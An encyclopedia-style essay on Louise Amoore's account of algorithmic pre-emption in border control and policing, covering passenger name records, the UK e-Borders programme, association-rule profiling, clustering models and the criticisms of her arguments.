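# Algorithmic anticipation in border control and policing: Louise Amoore's account of pre-emption and the debate over it

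## Acting on threats before they appear

Algorithmic anticipation is the use of rules or models, applied to data, to select people, vehicles and places for attention before anyone knows of an offence. Border agencies use it to choose which travellers to question and search, and police forces use it to choose where to patrol and whom to watch. Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, has studied such systems since the mid-2000s. She argues that these systems govern by acting on possible futures, and that this changes what a security decision is.

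A case from Manchester Airport shows how the practice ordinarily works. In August 2009, officers there received an advance alert about a passenger who had bought a ticket through a travel agent that turned out to be a youth hostel. They stopped the passenger and found eight kilos of heroin in the false bottom of a suitcase, and a similar booking later led them to another four kilos. Brodie Clark, then head of the UK Border Force, described the case in *Patrolling the borders* (2011), along with one from Luton Airport in March 2010. The Luton passenger had booked a one-way ticket eight days before departure and paid €276 for excess baggage on the day of travel. Earlier bookings showed the same pattern, with no bags on the way back. The luggage held 45 kilos of phenacetin, which dealers use to dilute drugs, disguised as semolina.

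It is legal to buy a ticket from a hostel or to pay for heavy bags. As the article describes them, the alerts were based on how the two passengers had booked and travelled, and it mentions no earlier offence by either. Clark chose successful cases, though, and does not say how many passengers with odd bookings were stopped by officers and found to be carrying nothing. The arrest figures in the same article, which include people wanted in connection with 18 murders and 27 rapes, come from a different procedure, in which the border agency compared passengers' names with lists of people the police were already seeking.

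### After 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made this kind of selection central to security policy. The United States was the first country to use airlines' booking data systematically and electronically, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011), a staff paper that accompanied a proposed EU law on the subject. It legislated for this straight after the attacks. Australia, Canada and New Zealand followed, and later Japan and South Korea. Before electronic transfer became possible, customs and police officers checked such records by hand for a limited number of flights.

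Part of the change was in the kind of event that agencies worried about. Insurers calculate risk from how often a harm has occurred and how bad it was. That works for burglaries and car crashes, but it helps little with an attack that has happened once or never and would do enormous damage. The publisher's summary of Amoore's *The Politics of Possibility* (2013) describes a politics preoccupied since 2001 with "low probability, high consequence" events, to which governments feel bound to respond however improbable they are. The 2002 US National Security Strategy made this approach doctrine by calling for action against emerging threats "before they are fully formed".

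The other part concerned the suspect, since a watch list finds only people whose names are already on it. The geographer Ben Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, observes that governments pictured the terrorist as someone who blends into the population and is sustained by abnormal flows of money and people. The task was to tell those flows from the good ones. Stopping all movement would have destroyed the commerce and freedom that the agencies were there to protect. Searching everyone was not feasible either, since airlines carried about 500 million passengers into and out of the EU in 2006 alone. Agencies therefore wanted a way to sort mostly harmless strangers before they reached the desk, and the airlines already held data that looked suitable.

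### Hazard, prevention, precaution, pre-emption, preparedness

A hazard is a source of possible future harm, such as a flood or an epidemic. Border and policing systems treat some travellers, drivers or places as hazards. Ways of acting on a hazard differ in how much people know about it and when they step in.

Prevention means acting on the known causes of a known kind of harm. Doctors who vaccinate children against measles know the virus, how it spreads and roughly what would happen without the vaccine.

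Precaution means acting on an identified threat whose probability is uncertain, before the damage becomes irreversible. For example, a government takes a precaution if it restricts the poultry trade after vets find a strain of bird flu and nobody can tell whether it will become able to spread between humans. Anderson's main example is climate policy, where governments have identified the danger but still argue about its size and timing. Because the threat is identified, the natural question is whether the precaution is proportionate to it.

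Pre-emption means acting before any specific threat has formed or been identified. For epidemics, Anderson cites the creation of new viruses as part of disease control, in which researchers make a strain that nature has not produced in order to get ahead of it. In this account, pre-emption starts new processes as well as halting existing ones. Anderson draws here on the philosopher Brian Massumi, who argues that pre-emption helps to produce the threats it fights. The standard example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It is hard to judge whether such an action is proportionate, because the threat it would be measured against does not yet exist.

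Preparedness means planning to limit the effects of an event that may be unavoidable, for example by setting up emergency medical centres, evacuation points and back-up communication systems. British planners built up such arrangements after the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, an emergency planning law that followed a fuel crisis and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

Anderson distinguishes only precaution, pre-emption and preparedness, and treats precaution as a preventative logic. Making prevention a separate category is useful for policing, where much of the work concerns familiar crimes with familiar causes. It also guards against calling every early intervention pre-emptive. Anderson classes new counter-terrorism laws as precaution, and reserves pre-emption for such things as war and the screening of everyday movements and transactions.

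The Manchester passenger fits none of these labels cleanly. Heroin smuggling is a known kind of harm with known methods, so one could call the search prevention. But if the threat is this particular passenger, identified only by an odd booking, the search looks like pre-emption. Much of the disagreement over algorithmic border control comes from this ambiguity, because defenders tend to describe the known crime and critics the unknown person.

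### One dataset, several uses

Most of these alerts are based on the passenger name record (PNR), the booking data that an airline holds on a traveller. The British Home Office's *Passenger name record data* lists its contents as travel dates and itinerary, ticket information, contact details, the travel agent, payment information, seat number and baggage. Passengers supply these details themselves and airlines keep them for commercial reasons, so nobody has verified them and many records have gaps. Advance passenger information, by contrast, comes from the machine-readable part of a passport and gives name, place of birth, nationality and document number. It helps officers establish who someone is, whereas PNR describes how they travel.

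The same records can serve several of the logics at once. In the plainest case of preparedness, health authorities can use seat numbers to trace people who sat near a passenger found to have a highly contagious disease. British rules allow the use of PNR against significant threats to public health, as well as against terrorism and serious crime. Storing the records for later investigations is also partly a form of preparedness. Detectives can search old bookings for a criminal's associates only because an agency kept everybody's bookings before it knew whose would matter. The Home Office must remove identifying details from the records after six months and may keep them for no more than five years.

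Checking a booking against a list of wanted people, or against telephone numbers and credit cards linked to crimes, is closer to prevention or precaution than to pre-emption, depending on how much the police know about what the listed person intends. European Commission officials valued PNR most as a way to find people "previously unsuspected of involvement in serious crime and terrorism" by comparing every booking with assessment criteria, meaning patterns that analysts had drawn from past records. The word pre-emption fits this use best, because the system singles out people nobody had suspected.

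In one of the Commission's cases, one use of the data led to another. Traffickers were sending couriers into Europe with drugs in their stomachs, many of them victims of trafficking themselves. Police in one member state identified the couriers because their tickets had been bought with stolen credit cards. Analysts then made this pattern a criterion, which led to arrests in other countries. In another case, traffickers checked in for a flight within the EU on false papers and at the same time for a flight to a third country on genuine ones, then boarded the EU flight from the departure lounge. Passport data alone would have shown two unremarkable passengers. The Commission's officials also argue that such criteria are fairer because they reduce the danger that border guards will choose whom to search by nationality or skin colour.

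The officials were arguing for a law, using examples that member states supplied. A few successes cannot show how often a criterion flags the wrong person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had objected to an earlier version of the proposal because it meant collecting data on very many innocent people, and the European Parliament doubted that the proposal had been shown to be necessary. The PNR rules that the EU eventually adopted, and the limits that its Court of Justice set on them, are discussed with the legal argument.

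### The parts of a risk-flagging system

Most systems of this type combine sources of data, a rule or model, a threshold, a flag, and an officer who receives the flag, though they differ in scale and technique. The Home Office's *Analysing data to identify risks at the UK border* (2022) describes a fairly typical one, the Border Risking and Targeting Capability. It takes in data from law enforcement, international partners and the border itself. Software sorts the data into persons, objects, locations and events, and links records that seem to concern the same person, so that someone whose name is spelled two ways need not be treated as two travellers.

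Analysts then write rules "based on patterns of observed suspicious behaviour", and an engine applies them to the incoming data. A rule modelled on the Luton case could pick out anyone with a one-way ticket, excess baggage paid for on the day, and no bags on previous return flights. The analysts can amend the rules after seeing the results. Other systems use a statistical or machine-learning model, which calculates from past examples how much weight to give each detail. This replacement of analysts' rules with models is important in Amoore's later work.

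A model usually produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold, the score at which the agency acts. Suppose that 100 travellers in a million carry drugs, and that a system flags 80 of them along with one per cent of everyone else, or 9,999 people. The hit rate, meaning the share of flags that turn up what the agency was looking for, is then about 0.8 per cent. The 9,999 are false positives, people whom the system flagged although the harm was absent. A higher threshold would spare many of them but let more smugglers through. The threshold cannot be decided on technical grounds alone, because the choice weighs inconvenience, or worse, for one group against harm to others. The hit rate falls as the harm gets rarer, and agencies turned to these systems after 2001 largely because of very rare harms.

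The officer usually sees only a risk flag, such as a score, a colour or an alert. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, a Home Office body of independent advisers, recommends a red, amber or green rating over a precise number in its *annual report 2022 to 2024* (2025), because human behaviour can affect how people interpret results. It also advises against automated decisions. The US Department of Homeland Security takes a similar position on paper. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) describes the main US system for screening travellers and cargo as a "decision support tool", which compares their details with enforcement records and risk-based scenarios. On this description, the officer makes the decision. But a colour shows neither the reasons for the flag nor the chance that it is wrong, so an officer who wants to disagree has little information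 to support a different judgement.

Police forces use the same parts in predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime and send officers accordingly. Place-based systems use the times and locations of past offences to mark the streets or map squares where new ones seem most likely, so that patrols can go there. Person-based systems forecast who will be involved in crime and give individuals a score or put them on a list. Flagging a street exposes everyone on it to extra attention, including people about whom the police hold no data, while a flagged person may carry the score from one encounter to the next. Border targeting mostly resembles the person-based kind, although a route or travel agent can bring suspicion on everyone who uses it, much as a flagged street does.

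### Amoore and the debate

Amoore has worked at Durham since 2005 and has studied these systems from inside and outside government. Durham University's *Biometric data in the age of algorithms*, an account of the research and its public effects, records that Amoore gave evidence to parliamentary inquiries on biometrics in 2014 and on algorithms in 2017. From December 2017 to May 2023 Amoore was an unpaid member of the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group. The work there included a group on large datasets and machine learning in immigration, and a February 2019 report on facial recognition, which recommended that police trials stop until Parliament had provided a legal framework. Amoore has therefore advised the department that runs the British systems, and Amoore's criticism of them does not depend on their working badly.

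In her early work, Amoore argues that a risk flag is a "data derivative", inferred from fragments of data and acted on with little regard to the person they came from. She later argues that machine learning has changed the border again, because models now learn from data what counts as normal or suspicious. She develops this into an ethical argument that a system that reduces many possible futures to one output can close off actions and political claims before anyone makes them.

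Other theorists of pre-emption, including Massumi, emphasise that action against a future threat can bring threats into being. Officials and researchers who defend risk targeting answer that agencies must choose whom to check in any case, and that tested rules work better than hunches. Critics concerned with equality reply that the data already reflect past discrimination, but disagree about whether better data would solve this problem. Lawyers ask whether resemblance to a pattern can ever justify a search. Fieldworkers who have observed analysts and officers doubt that agencies behave as the theories describe, since staff ignore flags, improvise and struggle with poor software. The US Border Patrol now uses traffic data to pick out drivers far from any crossing, a programme that tests all of these positions.

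## Amoore's first account: risk flags built from associations in data

Amoore built her first account largely on one British programme, e-Borders, which the Home Office began planning in 2003. The programme was meant to collect data on everyone entering or leaving the country and analyse it before they reached the border. Its pilot, Project Semaphore, ran on an IBM system and started receiving data in January 2005. The Home Office told a House of Lords committee in May 2008 that the pilot had captured 47 million passenger movements and issued over 20,000 alerts, which led to more than 1,800 arrests and other interventions.

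Semaphore checked passport data against watch lists. From October 2005 it also compared booking data from selected routes with profiles of risky behaviour. Amoore writes mainly about these profiles.

Amoore's earlier article *Biometric borders* (2006) examined US-VISIT, a United States programme that took fingerprints and photographs from foreign visitors. It argued that such programmes turn travellers' own bodies into places where the border operates. Risk profiling was already important in that article, because it separated business and leisure travel from movement that officials feared. But the process still depended on the body, since a fingerprint is meant to establish who someone is. Her later work concerns flags that can be raised without establishing identity. *Data derivatives* (2011) quotes a designer of border software who said of the people in the analysis, "We just don't know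 their name yet".

That remark comes from interviews that Amoore carried out between March and September 2009 with e-Borders officials at Heathrow, software designers in London, and consultants and European Commission representatives in Brussels. They were describing a system that was still under construction, and much of it was never delivered. In July 2010 the Home Office terminated its contract with the main supplier, the defence company Raytheon, over missed milestones. By March 2015 it had spent at least £830 million on e-Borders and its successors, according to *E-borders and successor programmes* (2015), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Semaphore, meant as a trial, became the working system. The National Audit Office's *Digital Services at the Border* (2020) describes it as a 16-year-old legacy system that the Home Office still wanted to replace.

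The profiles also covered far fewer people than the interviews suggest. *'Exporting the border'?*, John Vine's 2013 inspection as chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that e-Borders received booking data from 11 carriers on 16.2 million passenger movements a year, compared with passport data on 142 million. Most travellers in the system were therefore checked against a watch list but never profiled, so Amoore's account is more reliable on how designers thought about the technique than on what happened at a typical British airport.

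### From shopping baskets to passengers

The profiles took the form of association rules, of the form "if these items occur together, expect this one". Amoore illustrates how such rules might work at a border, but does not present her examples as rules copied from the system. The combination of past travel to Pakistan, a stay of over three months and a flight that somebody else paid for might lead to a flag and detention. A cash payment, a certain meal and a certain route might lead to a search. If two tickets were bought with one credit card and the passengers chose seats apart, officers might ask a set of questions.

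The method comes from retail, where bar-code scanners had made it possible for supermarkets to record what each customer bought on each visit. Three IBM researchers, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), worked out how to search these records for patterns in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*. They give the example that 90 per cent of transactions with bread and butter also include milk. A manager could use such rules to arrange shelves, or to guess which other sales would suffer if the store stopped selling bagels, without knowing why people buy the goods together. Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004), in their lecture notes *Association Analysis*, credit this paper and a 1994 sequel with the birth of data mining.

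Analysts commonly judge a rule of the form "if X, then Y" by three numbers:

- **Support** = transactions containing both X and Y ÷ all transactions
- **Confidence** = transactions containing both X and Y ÷ transactions containing X
- **Lift** = confidence ÷ the share of all transactions that contain Y

Agrawal and colleagues used support, which measures how common the combination is, and confidence, which measures how often the rule holds when its conditions are met. Later analysts added lift, which compares the rule with chance. If 80 per cent of all baskets contain milk, a rule leading from bread to milk with a confidence of 80 per cent has a lift of 1, and knowing that a basket contains bread doesn't help predict whether it contains milk. A lift above 1 would mean that milk turns up more often than usual in baskets with bread.

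The 1993 algorithm finds every combination of items whose support exceeds a chosen minimum, then keeps the rules that also reach a minimum confidence. It can skip most combinations because if a pair of items is too rare, so is every larger set that includes it. *Life Beyond Big Data*, an article by Amoore and Volha Piotukh, quotes Agrawal on how this changed analysts' work. Analysts used to make a hypothesis and test it, whereas now the software generates all the rules and people then argue about which are valuable.

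Border agencies had to adapt the method. In a shop's rule, "then" introduces another item in the data, such as milk, whereas in Amoore's border rules it introduces an action, such as a search. A correlation cannot determine that action, so somebody has to set a threshold. Retailers also use support to discard rare combinations, which bring in little money and may be flukes, but security agencies are often looking for exactly those. Amoore and Piotukh call the threshold of support and confidence "a border in itself", since crossing it brings a traveller to the authorities' attention.

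### The offline team

One designer whom Amoore interviewed distinguished "real time decision making" from the work of an "offline team" who analyse the data and set the rules. At the pilot, mathematicians and software designers did this offline work by questioning immigration, customs, police and counter-terrorism staff in what one of them called a "rapid fire Q & A". They asked what the age range should be on a route that drug couriers use, whether a one-way ticket should count for more when the seating looks odd, and whether a risk score above 50 per cent is a useful sign at a particular time of day.

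An e-Borders official described an experienced customs officer who could look through pages of data on sea voyages, notice a journey with several legs between ports and a cash payment, and recognise a contract seaman on the way home. The team wanted "to automate that kind of intuition". By this account, the rules began partly as the working knowledge of staff, which the designers then tested against data. That makes them closer to the analysts' rules in the Home Office's later targeting system than to software that finds patterns by itself.

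The officer at the desk does not see this discussion. A consultant told Amoore that the offline analysis was complex but had to reach border staff "in a decisive format". Amoore compares the result to a film, in which viewers see continuous movement because they do not notice the dark gaps between the frames. A flag looks like a complete judgement of a traveller, although the team inferred it from a few booking details with gaps between them.

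The choices behind the rules can be openly political. According to Amoore, after the London bombings of July 2005 Tony Blair, then prime minister, asked that Semaphore cover flights from Pakistan. The rules gained a new person of interest, "the British citizen of Pakistani origin". In *Security and the incalculable*, Amoore (2014) argues that such rules are political before anyone applies them, because arranging the combinations already has effects in the world. Her later writing on ethics considers what this means for the officer's responsibility.

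### The ski routes

One rule combined a one-way ticket, payment by a third party and a booking made less than five days before travel. It kept flagging people on ski routes who had injured themselves on holiday and whose insurance companies had bought them seats home at short notice. The team added particular flight routes to the rule, so that such bookings no longer counted in the same way on those routes.

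To illustrate this kind of correction, suppose that 200 of 100,000 passengers (0.2 per cent) are of real interest to the authorities. The original rule flags 400 passengers, including eight of the 200. Its support is 0.008 per cent (8 ÷ 100,000) and its confidence is 2 per cent (8 ÷ 400), so its lift is 10 (2 ÷ 0.2). The team then finds that 250 of the flagged passengers were ski travellers, none of them of interest, and excludes them.

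| Invented figures | Original rule | Ski travellers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged | 400 | 150 |
| Flagged and of interest | 8 | 8 |
| False positives | 392 | 142 |
| Confidence | 2% | 5.3% |
| Lift | 10 | 26.7 |
| Of interest but missed | 192 | 192 |

The original rule was already much better than chance, since 400 passengers picked at random would include, on average, fewer than one person of interest. The correction flags 250 fewer people without losing any detections. But about 95 per cent of those the new rule flags are innocent, and it still misses 192 of the 200 people of interest, because excluding people from the flagged group cannot find anyone new. The correction may also create a weakness if smugglers learn that officers have stopped worrying about last-minute tickets from Geneva.

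In reality nobody would know about the 200, because an agency learns only about the passengers its officers stop. That is enough to estimate confidence, but to estimate lift the agency also needs the rate among passengers in general, which would require checking some people at random. Where anyone has measured actual false-positive rates, they are part of the case for risk targeting.

A retailer would probably never have seen this rule, because software set to a minimum support of even 0.1 per cent would have discarded it as too rare. In a shop, a weak rule leads to a badly placed shelf, but here 392 people may have to open their bags.

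### A norm that moves

Amoore concludes from the ski routes that false hits "can never be errors in the terms of the derivative", because the team uses them to revise the rules. Even a search that finds nothing teaches the designers something about how ordinary people travel.

Amoore calls this a mobile norm. The idea builds on a contrast drawn by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. A school or an army sets a standard in advance and trains people to meet it, whereas what Foucault called security begins with the different patterns that already exist in a population and works out from them which variations matter. In Amoore's version, these patterns keep changing as new data arrive. The deputy director of e-Borders told her that an anomaly would be "Only self-evident on this particular day, at this particular time". After the ski correction, a late one-way ticket paid for by a stranger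 is normal on a flight from Geneva, though it may still be suspicious on one from elsewhere.

The system therefore also uses data from innocent travellers. One of Amoore's interviewees in Brussels said that passenger data help first to assess the individual traveller, and then to show "how normal people travel compared to other kinds of people". A business traveller who passes an automatic gate without trouble adds a little to the pattern the system will use to assess somebody else. Nobody can be sure of conforming to this norm, because it is unpublished and may change from one month to the next.

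Amoore's account depends on results getting back to the offline team, and the British evidence suggests that this feedback was unreliable. Vine examined a sample of alerts from September 2012. In nine of the 33 immigration alerts, staff at Heathrow reported that they had not encountered the passenger, but Vine checked the passport scans and found that eight of the nine had gone through passport control. Six of the 16 smuggling alerts had produced no feedback. These alerts came from lists of known people, not profiles, so they do not directly test the tuning of rules. But profiles would have relied on many of the same staff for feedback, and a team incorrectly told that a passenger was not encountered will draw the wrong conclusion from the alert.

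"Never errors" also goes too far as a description of method. Laboratories use a medical test's false positives to adjust its threshold, without concluding that the test was right about the healthy patients. Amoore has noticed that a false positive does the designers little harm and may even help them, but the passenger on crutches who has missed a train has good reason to call it a mistake.

### Precision without accuracy

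The ski example also illustrates her claim that these systems are designed for precision rather than accuracy. She takes the distinction from the historian of science Lorraine Daston, who uses precision to mean how clear and exact a concept is, whether or not it fits the world. Amoore argues that designers care less about whether the data capture a person's circumstances than about whether they can refine the rule. The skiers' bookings were accurate in every field, so more accurate data would not have fixed the problem, which was what the team had inferred from them.

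Amoore's use of "precision" can confuse readers who know statistics, where the word means the confidence, or hit rate, of a rule like this one, which measures its fit with the world. In the invented example, the hit rate rises from 2 to 5.3 per cent, and the rule becomes more precise in both Amoore's sense and the statistical one. The designers clearly cared about fit to that extent.

Some of the indifference to accuracy may come from poor management rather than a new way of reasoning. The National Audit Office found that the Home Office had no measures of data quality before 2014 and had concentrated on collecting more data. Officials can neglect accuracy because their theory of knowledge does not require it, or because checking is expensive and nobody has asked them to do it. The two look much the same from outside, but better management would correct only the second.

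### The comparison with finance

Amoore calls the flag a data derivative, after financial derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. For example, an investor who buys an option on a company's shares can gain or lose as the share price moves without owning any shares. Amoore quotes Dick Bryan and Michael Rafferty, who write on the political economy of derivatives, on how these contracts can "unbundle any asset into constituent attributes" so that each can be traded separately.

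A flag similarly separates attributes from a person. The software links the payment method, route and booking date to each other, detached from the traveller and the reasons for the journey. The resulting flag can then pass between databases and agencies without the circumstances behind it. Amoore writes that it rests "on what can be imagined and inferred about who we might be". Pricing certain derivatives also depends on correlation, because a trader must assume how far different borrowers' defaults will occur together.

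The book that followed, *The Politics of Possibility*, centres on this exchange between business and security. Amoore traces techniques through risk consulting, commercial logistics and computer science, and shows how a designer of software to combat casino and insurance fraud becomes a resource for homeland security. The article gives a British example, a group of designers who supplied the government with social network analysis tools they had first developed to study customers. The borrowing of methods is therefore well documented, and association rules are a clear case.

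The analogy with derivatives is weak in several ways as an account of how flags work, though. A derivative such as an option has terms of settlement. The share price on the day it expires determines what it is worth, and one party gains what the other loses. A flag has no settlement date or price. If it is wrong, the agency pays for an officer's time, and the traveller, who never agreed to the contract, bears the rest of the loss.

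Derivatives also depend on what underlies them. The products behind the sub-prime crisis lost their value because borrowers stopped repaying. Amoore says these products were indifferent to house prices and to borrowers' ability to repay, but that may have been true of the traders rather than the products. She partly concedes this later in the article, where she says that rising foreclosures in 2006 should have signalled a growing problem. Her parallel from security is the attempted bombing of a transatlantic flight on 25 December 2009. She writes that commentators blamed a failure to "join up the dots" in booking data, when officials could have noticed a name that was already on a watch list. In both examples, people stopped looking at underlying facts that still mattered.

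### Why limits on collection miss the point

Amoore thinks that most public argument about passenger data, which has concerned what governments may collect and for how long, misunderstands the technique. The flag comes from the relation between items of data, but restrictions have applied to the items themselves. After European objections, the United States received 19 booking fields instead of 34, and Canada's privacy commissioner had meal choices filtered out because they could reveal a passenger's culture. Designers also told Amoore that they did not want to hoard data. One spoke of "throwing away an item of data if it doesn't help", and the UK Borders Agency said that it was throwing away the straw from the proverbial haystack. Once the software has produced the flag, or the team has improved the rule, the booking can be discarded.

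Amoore and Piotukh extend the argument to two other privacy proposals: that analysts should respect the context in which people gave their data, and that people should have a right to have their data deleted. They reply that this kind of analytics strips out the context anyway, and that an association drawn from a person's data can be kept after the data is deleted. They are equally doubtful about limiting searches to suspects and questions that an agency has specified in advance. The software needs the mass of ordinary data to work out which questions are interesting, so it can identify a person "of interest" only after the fact.

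Limits on collection had more effect in Britain than this implies. A rule about third-party payment cannot work if the agency does not receive the method of payment, and the Home Office told the Lords committee that airlines usually held fewer than half of the 19 fields the pilot could use. In 2015 the department was receiving booking data on only 20 per cent of journeys, partly because governments disagreed about how European law applied to flights within the EU. Staff who selected passengers at Heathrow told Vine that they would no longer be able to profile for drugs on those flights if a proposed European directive did not cover them.

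The agencies also kept some of the data. One purpose of e-Borders was to record who had travelled and when, and its targeting centre received about 200 requests a day to search people's past movements. The designers Amoore interviewed were probably describing the analytical software, which may well have discarded whatever it did not need. But the wider programme was building an archive, to which ordinary rules about retention and access plainly apply.

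A narrower point still holds, and it is a good one. Protecting people from bad inferences requires somebody to examine the inferences themselves, including the combinations that the team tried and the threshold that it chose. If a regulator removes the meal field, the offline team may find that a route, a travel agent and a date of travel pick out nearly the same passengers, and no rule about collection will have stopped them. Such a rule would not have helped the skiers either, because everyone agrees that airlines may hold their data.

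### Whether a flag predicts anything

Amoore argues in the article that the data derivative does not try to predict the future, unlike methods that project past patterns forward. She follows Massumi, who wrote that pre-emption makes the consequences of a possible event present while remaining "indifferent to its actual occurrence". The derivative matters because it lets someone act under uncertainty, whether or not the event would have happened.

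Her own evidence makes this hard to accept as it stands. Confidence is a frequency in past data, and anyone who applies it to next week's passengers is making a forecast. The team changed the rule on ski routes because its forecasts there were bad. People asked whether a score above 50 per cent was a useful indicator because they cared whether flagged passengers were carrying anything. Managers cared too. The 2007 business case for e-Borders promised 8,200 arrests a year on the strength of the pilot, and Vine measured the programme against that figure. Vine also counted 26 interceptions between April and December 2012 that came from "Rules Based Targeting", the official name for the profiles, with seizures worth over £16 million. The rules led officers to drugs, so they had some predictive value.

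Amoore's best reply, which she does not spell out in this form, starts from the confidence of the rule. At a confidence of 2 per cent, or even 5.3 per cent, any flagged passenger has most probably done nothing wrong. An officer who treated the flag as a prediction about that passenger would let them through. The officer still stops them, because the flag has made a possibility definite enough to act on, and the stop would have been just as proper under the rules if the bag had contained only clothes. In that sense the action does not depend on how things turn out, which fits the subtitle of her book, *Risk and Security Beyond Probability*.

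A defender of risk targeting can explain the same stop as a weighing of probability against harm. Searching a bag takes little effort and a shipment of heroin does great harm, so a 2 per cent chance of finding one may justify a search, much as doctors send patients for further tests even though most will turn out to be healthy. This explanation works well for smuggling, where an agency can count what its officers find and drop a rule that leads to no finds.

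It works much less well for terrorist attacks, because there are hardly any past cases to tune a rule on. When officers question a passenger who fits a terrorist profile and no attack follows, they cannot tell whether they deterred an attacker or delayed an innocent traveller. During the 2012 London Olympics, police ran a counter-terrorism profile at three airports. It matched 27 people, and Special Branch officers intercepted 19 of them on arrival. Officials told Vine that the profiling had been very successful, but the inspection report does not record what, if anything, officers found on them.

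## Amoore's later account: borders drawn by machine learning

The offline team at e-Borders had argued over age ranges and one-way tickets, and when a rule kept picking out injured skiers, its members could see which condition to change. Amoore's later work is about systems for which nobody writes such conditions. In *The deep border*, Amoore (2021) argues that neural networks, programs that learn from examples how to sort new cases, are producing a different kind of border. She calls it the deep border because models derive it from data rather than from rules written in advance.

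The article began as a lecture to geographers in September 2021. In it, Amoore revises her argument from fifteen years earlier that travellers carry the border in their bodies, which she now thinks "has not quite been borne out". She argues that a border can also lie in a model that sorts people by what they seem inclined to do and can apply the result to someone who has never been near a frontier.

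"Deep" here refers to neural networks with many layers of simple units, in which each layer works on the output of the one before. In a network that recognises images, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. Amoore thinks that depth also has a political appeal, because if extra layers can solve hard problems in computing, officials may hope that they can also settle what to do about immigration.

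### Functions, features and clusters

A function here maps inputs to an output, such as a traveller's details to a risk score. To train a model, engineers show it past cases and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the ones they want. Amoore emphasises a mathematical result usually summarised as saying that a large enough neural network can approximate any function. The result establishes only that suitable weights exist, though a government may take it as a guarantee that every problem has a solution. Training may not find those weights, and the inputs may not contain the information needed. If nothing in the booking data distinguishes smugglers from other passengers, adding layers will only help the network memorise past cases.

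A feature is an attribute that a model uses to represent its examples. In older systems people chose the attributes, and Amoore gives the example of a rule of the form "if nationality X and travel Y, then high risk, otherwise low risk". Anyone reading such a rule can see which attributes make a person suspect. In *Machine learning political orders*, Amoore (2022) quotes Agrawal, who helped invent the search for association rules, on a homeland security model that dealt with a site in Pakistan. He explained that the characteristics that interested the analysts "are written into the rules".

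People give a learned model examples instead of conditions. Suppose an agency trains one on records of a million past travellers, each marked with whether officers found drugs. The model may learn a feature that has no ordinary name, combining route, time of booking and number of bags in whatever proportions happened to separate those cases. An engineer can still test how changing the number of bags affects the score, but a traveller's lawyer has no written rule about nationality X to challenge.

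A cluster is a group of examples that lie close together in those features. Clustering software usually starts with a guess at the groups, then moves examples between them until the groups fit better. A textbook that Amoore quotes says the aim is to identify "natural communities" in the data. She distrusts the phrase because states also claim that the nations inside their borders are natural communities. Membership of a cluster depends on distance from its centre, which keeps moving. A person may therefore truthfully object that they do not resemble the others in a cluster, but still cannot be sure of staying outside it.

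### A traveller who changes group

Suppose a model scores each traveller on two scales and finds two groups. The centre of each group is the average position of its members. One centre is at (1, 1) and the other at (5, 5). Officers have found most past smugglers in the second group, so the agency treats anyone nearer to that group's centre as high risk. A traveller at (2.8, 2.8) is nearer to the low-risk centre and goes through.

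Then data arrive on twenty other people, all close to (3.5, 3.5). They are nearer to (5, 5) than to (1, 1), so they join the high-risk group. If that group had ten members before, its new centre is at (4, 4), because (10 × 5 + 20 × 3.5) ÷ 30 = 4.

| Position of the high-risk centre | Traveller's distance to the low-risk centre | Traveller's distance to the high-risk centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
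| (5, 5) | 2.55 | 3.11 | Low risk |
| (4, 4) | 2.55 | 1.70 | High risk |

The traveller is now classed as high risk despite having done nothing new, not even booking a ticket. Nobody has caught the twenty newcomers with drugs; they joined the group only because of where their data points lay. If the software adds the traveller as well, the group's centre shifts again, to about (3.96, 3.96), slightly closer to other people like the traveller.

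Amoore described this effect in an interview with Krystian Woznicki, in *The politics of artificial intelligence* (2018). She said that an algorithm that leads to somebody's detention has learned to recognise that person "on the basis of the attributes of others". She added that such learning is "in no sense fully autonomous". People select and label the training data, and she had often heard analysts and police operators say that they could "just move the threshold" if the output was not useful.

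That qualification is weaker in *The deep border*, where she writes that the clustering model determines who counts as non-compliant. Clustering software sorts people into groups but does not identify which groups are dangerous. In the example, the agency applied the label "high risk" after looking at where past smugglers fell among the groups. A critic or a court can examine that step fairly easily by asking which past cases the agency used and how officers came to record them. The example also assumes that the agency lets the groups update as data arrive. It could instead fix the model, test it and replace it once a year, so that the traveller's rating would change only when the model was replaced.

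### How much is new

Some of this was already true of written rules. The ski correction also changed how the system treated some passengers who had done nothing new, and Agrawal's software could find rules that no analyst had thought of. Clustering is decades old, and the example above does not require a neural network.

Learned features do change one thing, which is that nobody has to put the suspicion into words. An association rule connects items that somebody has already named, while a deep network can build its own items from raw data. Amoore told Woznicki that an "association of attributes" was replacing the old association rule. The designers at e-Borders could recognise the skiers among their false hits, but engineers with a learned model might see only that false positives had risen, and would have to investigate to find out who those people were.

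Amoore connects this loss of stated criteria with a change in British policy. The Home Office's "hostile environment" made it harder for people without legal status to rent homes, open bank accounts or get health care. In 2017 the Home Office began to call it the "compliant environment". Amoore compares a hostile environment to a locked door, and a compliant one to a door whose locks keep changing, so that nobody can be certain their key will fit. The comparison suits the traveller at (2.8, 2.8), but her evidence about Britain is thin, because she asserts that immigration models find clusters of non-compliant people in health and social media data without describing any particular model that does.

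### Amara Majeed

*The deep border* opens with a case of mistaken identity. On 25 April 2019 Amara Majeed, a Muslim American whose parents came from Sri Lanka, woke to find her photograph circulating worldwide. The Sri Lankan authorities had published it under another woman's name, among pictures of people wanted over the Easter Sunday bombings four days earlier. Later that day the police issued a correction, admitting that they had mistakenly used photographs of her from the internet. Majeed received racist abuse and death threats. According to Amoore, a facial recognition program had produced a similarity score above the threshold the state had set for a match.

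Modern programs of this kind generally use deep networks, which turn each face into a list of numbers that software can compare. If the police used one, learned features contributed to what happened. The case also shows how much can depend on a threshold, and how little a correction repairs once a picture has spread. But the police were looking for a particular named woman and mistook Majeed for her. That is a failure of the biometric border, which Amoore described in 2006, and it does not involve clusters of suspicious people.

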